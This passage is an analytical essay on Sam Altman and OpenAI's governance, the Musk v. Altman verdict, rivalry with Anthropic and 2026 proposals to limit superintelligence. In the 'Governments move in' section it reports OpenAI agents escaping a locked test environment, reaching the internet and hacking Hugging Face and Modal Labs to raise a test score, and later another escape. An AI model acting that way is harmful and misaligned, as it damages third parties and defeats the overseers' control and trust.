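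Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which would have given them control of the company. Altman publicly rejected the offer within hours and proposed to buy Twitter, which Musk owned, for a tenth of the sum. The decision belonged to OpenAI's directors, who unanimously rejected the offer four days later. The bid was still awkward for them because the for-profit company would have to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and Musk had just put a high price on that control. His lawyers told the court that he would drop the bid if the directors abandoned the conversion.

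Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the conversion before a trial. In April OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit, and twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting him.

On 11 April 2025 Altman appeared on stage at TED with Chris Anderson, the head of the organisation. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Anderson brought up the Ring of Power, the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts those who carry it. He said Musk thought the ring had corrupted Altman, added that people could say the same of Musk, and asked Altman if he ever felt it. Altman asked how he was doing compared with other chief executives who had gained a lot of power, then asked for an example of something he had done "where you think I've been corrupted by power".

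Anderson cited OpenAI's move towards profit as an example, but weakened it by adding that he did not think money motivated Altman. He was more worried that competition might make it impossible to develop AI at the right pace. He did not mention the board crisis, a stronger example because Altman had admitted to Fridman a year earlier that the directors' power to fire him had not worked in practice. Altman did not address the point about competition and said that his life felt "shockingly the same as before".

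Later Anderson asked whether the companies could agree to slow down. Altman answered that the companies already held back products that were unsafe or not ready, and he called the image of a "crazy race or sprint" a caricature. Yet he had told the audience to meet AI with caution rather than fear, because otherwise people who used AI to do better would overtake them. He no longer supported the licensing agency he had proposed to the Senate in 2023, though he still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models.

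Anderson then suggested a small summit to agree on common safety limits. Altman was "much more interested" in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted, and he disliked leaving such decisions to elites. Anderson objected that users don't necessarily see where the next step could lead. Even if users tell OpenAI what they want, they also have no way to make it comply.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October it completed a different restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Microsoft received 27% of the company and the nonprofit received 26%.

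The restructuring was a compromise that removed the cap on investors' returns and let the nonprofit keep its power over the board. But the directors in 2023 also had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and it was not enough to keep him out. The restructuring did not test whether anyone could now use the nonprofit's formal authority against him.

### "Being the one to control AGI"

A year later Altman used the image of the ring himself. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at his home in San Francisco. It bounced off the house and hurt nobody, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Four days earlier the New Yorker had published an investigation in which former colleagues accused him of habitual lying. He responded to both in a personal blog post. According to Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity*, he apologised to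 people he had hurt and said he was not proud of his fear of conflict or of how he had behaved towards the old board.

Altman also tried to explain why the AI companies fight so much, in a passage that PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes at length. He blamed the "Shakespearean drama" between the companies on a single idea: "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it." AGI, he wrote, "makes people do crazy things". The ring in his comparison was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

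This is the closest he has come to explaining his March 2024 forecast. In this account, people struggle because each believes that somebody will end up in control and fears that it will be someone else. He proposed sharing the technology widely, so that nobody has the ring, and keeping democratic institutions stronger than companies. OpenAI, he wrote, wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer's writer wondered why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to make the technology democratic.

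Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had a more specific complaint. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he agreed wholeheartedly that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies, but wrote that when legislatures had tried to regulate AI, OpenAI had "fought them at every turn". He gave four examples:

- OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for the leading AI companies. The governor vetoed it.
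- While California was considering SB 53, a bill on transparency, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported it. The company was looking into whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits.
- It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act.
- It backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability when people used its models to cause serious harm, provided that it had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and that it published safety reports.

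A company can oppose a bill and still support democratic control, and Newton conceded that lobbying is, to some extent, part of the democratic process. His best example is the Illinois bill, because OpenAI was asking for a law that would make it less accountable. Altman had told Fridman in 2024 that governments needed to set rules for companies like his.

About two weeks after Newton's column, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's position more formally in *Our principles*, without discussing the bills. He wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI much preferred the second. He also wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions. He accepted that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

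Altman also had an answer to the objection that a company committed to sharing power would not expand so fast. He said OpenAI believed in "universal prosperity" and wanted to make AI cheap enough for everyone, so it was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was still relatively small. That may well be true, but the same data centres can also help OpenAI train its next model before its competitors train theirs, so the purchases are just as consistent with trying to win a race.

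The Decoder pointed out that Altman's alternative to control by a few companies was access for everyone, rather than a variety of competing providers. On that logic, OpenAI can stay at the centre and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. The criticism is fair, because access lets a person with a ChatGPT account do more than before but gives them no say in what OpenAI builds next or on what terms people can use it. Altman did promise democratic decisions as well as access. But he also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and promised only to be open about when and why its principles changed.

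### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit began the day after Altman published his principles. Musk now wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him, and he wanted the court to remove Altman from the board. He did not win Altman's removal, which the directors had also failed to achieve in 2023.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided against Musk in less than two hours on 18 May 2026. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jurors' unanimous finding and immediately dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

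The jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit had passed. Fortune (2026) stressed that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as proof that it was right on that question, though Altman kept his seat and OpenAI kept its new structure. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

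### The rivalry with Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and over which company the public should trust with powerful AI. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo that Platformer called "pugnacious". She wrote that Anthropic appealed to fear, favoured restriction and thought "a small group of elites" should control AI. She also accused it of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Anthropic had last reported $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion, so by her figures OpenAI was still ahead. Platformer found that accounting rules allow both companies' methods and that nobody outside the companies could check the size of the gap.

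Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that its leaders "should stop caricaturing Anthropic" because tribalism was hindering urgently needed cooperation on safety. The memo used Altman's concern about concentrated power as a sales argument. Altman may have done something similar in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported his worry that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* interpreted the comments as referring to Amodei.

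The two companies' policies, however, were moving closer together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

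Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading projects and slow them down when necessary. They wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". They also repeated that a future with widely distributed power would be safer, and promised to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

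The first goal on their list, though, was an automated AI researcher. They expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and thought that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research alongside its staff. They wanted such systems because they thought people would need them to make AI safe. But a company that automates research first could also get ahead of its rivals, which would concentrate power. The plan's only safeguard against that risk is the international body, which does not exist yet.

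A blogger who had discussed AGI with Altman was uneasy about this. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) credits checks and balances, rather than saintly presidents, for the survival of American democracy, and argues that developers must build the distribution of power into AI from the start. Otherwise, "centralized means" may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

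Some of the companies' own researchers thought both were failing. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Pachocki had written two days earlier that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Each company wanted everyone to slow down but stood to lose if it slowed down alone.

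### Governments move in

By mid-2026 the US government was deciding which AI models companies could release. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some advanced systems and allowing others, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Then, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The breach was an argument for stricter oversight, and Axios reported that it rattled even Altman.

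On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In October The Information reported that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence" such as OpenAI. These steps gave the government a role in supervising the companies but not control of them, and that role is limited for now because the commitments are voluntary.

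Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In October he told OpenAI's staff about the industry's three proposals for developing AI safely.

The proposal that one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" is the opposite of the remedy in his April post, because the winner would keep control of AGI by force. The image probably comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used burning the world's GPUs as an example of a drastic act the first builders of AGI might take to stop everyone else. The Information also filed its report under the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, so one of the other proposals was probably a similar inspectorate, like the international body that Altman and Pachocki had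 called for in June.

### The proposal of 30 November 2026

Altman had told Fridman that losing control of AGI itself was not his top worry at the time. By late 2026 he was addressing that risk alongside the danger of control by a few people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

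Altman and Brockman proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not.

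Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that this was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes a little too far, because a limit that can rise still restrains a company if somebody else has the authority to refuse to raise it. But Altman and Brockman gave nobody that authority.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that Altman, as the head of one of the world's biggest AI laboratories, might be able to do something about the pace himself. OpenAI says that after an agent escaped from a training environment in September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants common rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

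Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development a few hours before OpenAI published its proposal. He announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. He also said that Anthropic would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. So both companies have shown that they can slow down without anyone's permission, but only for short periods.

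Altman and Brockman also justified continuing to compete by saying that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This is OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it cannot share power while racing to lead, since several strong laboratories can keep one another from dominating. The argument is compatible with the call for limits if the laboratories all compete under the same limits. But whoever set those limits, and decided when to raise them, would have great power over all the laboratories, and companies and governments would have good reason to fight over that role.
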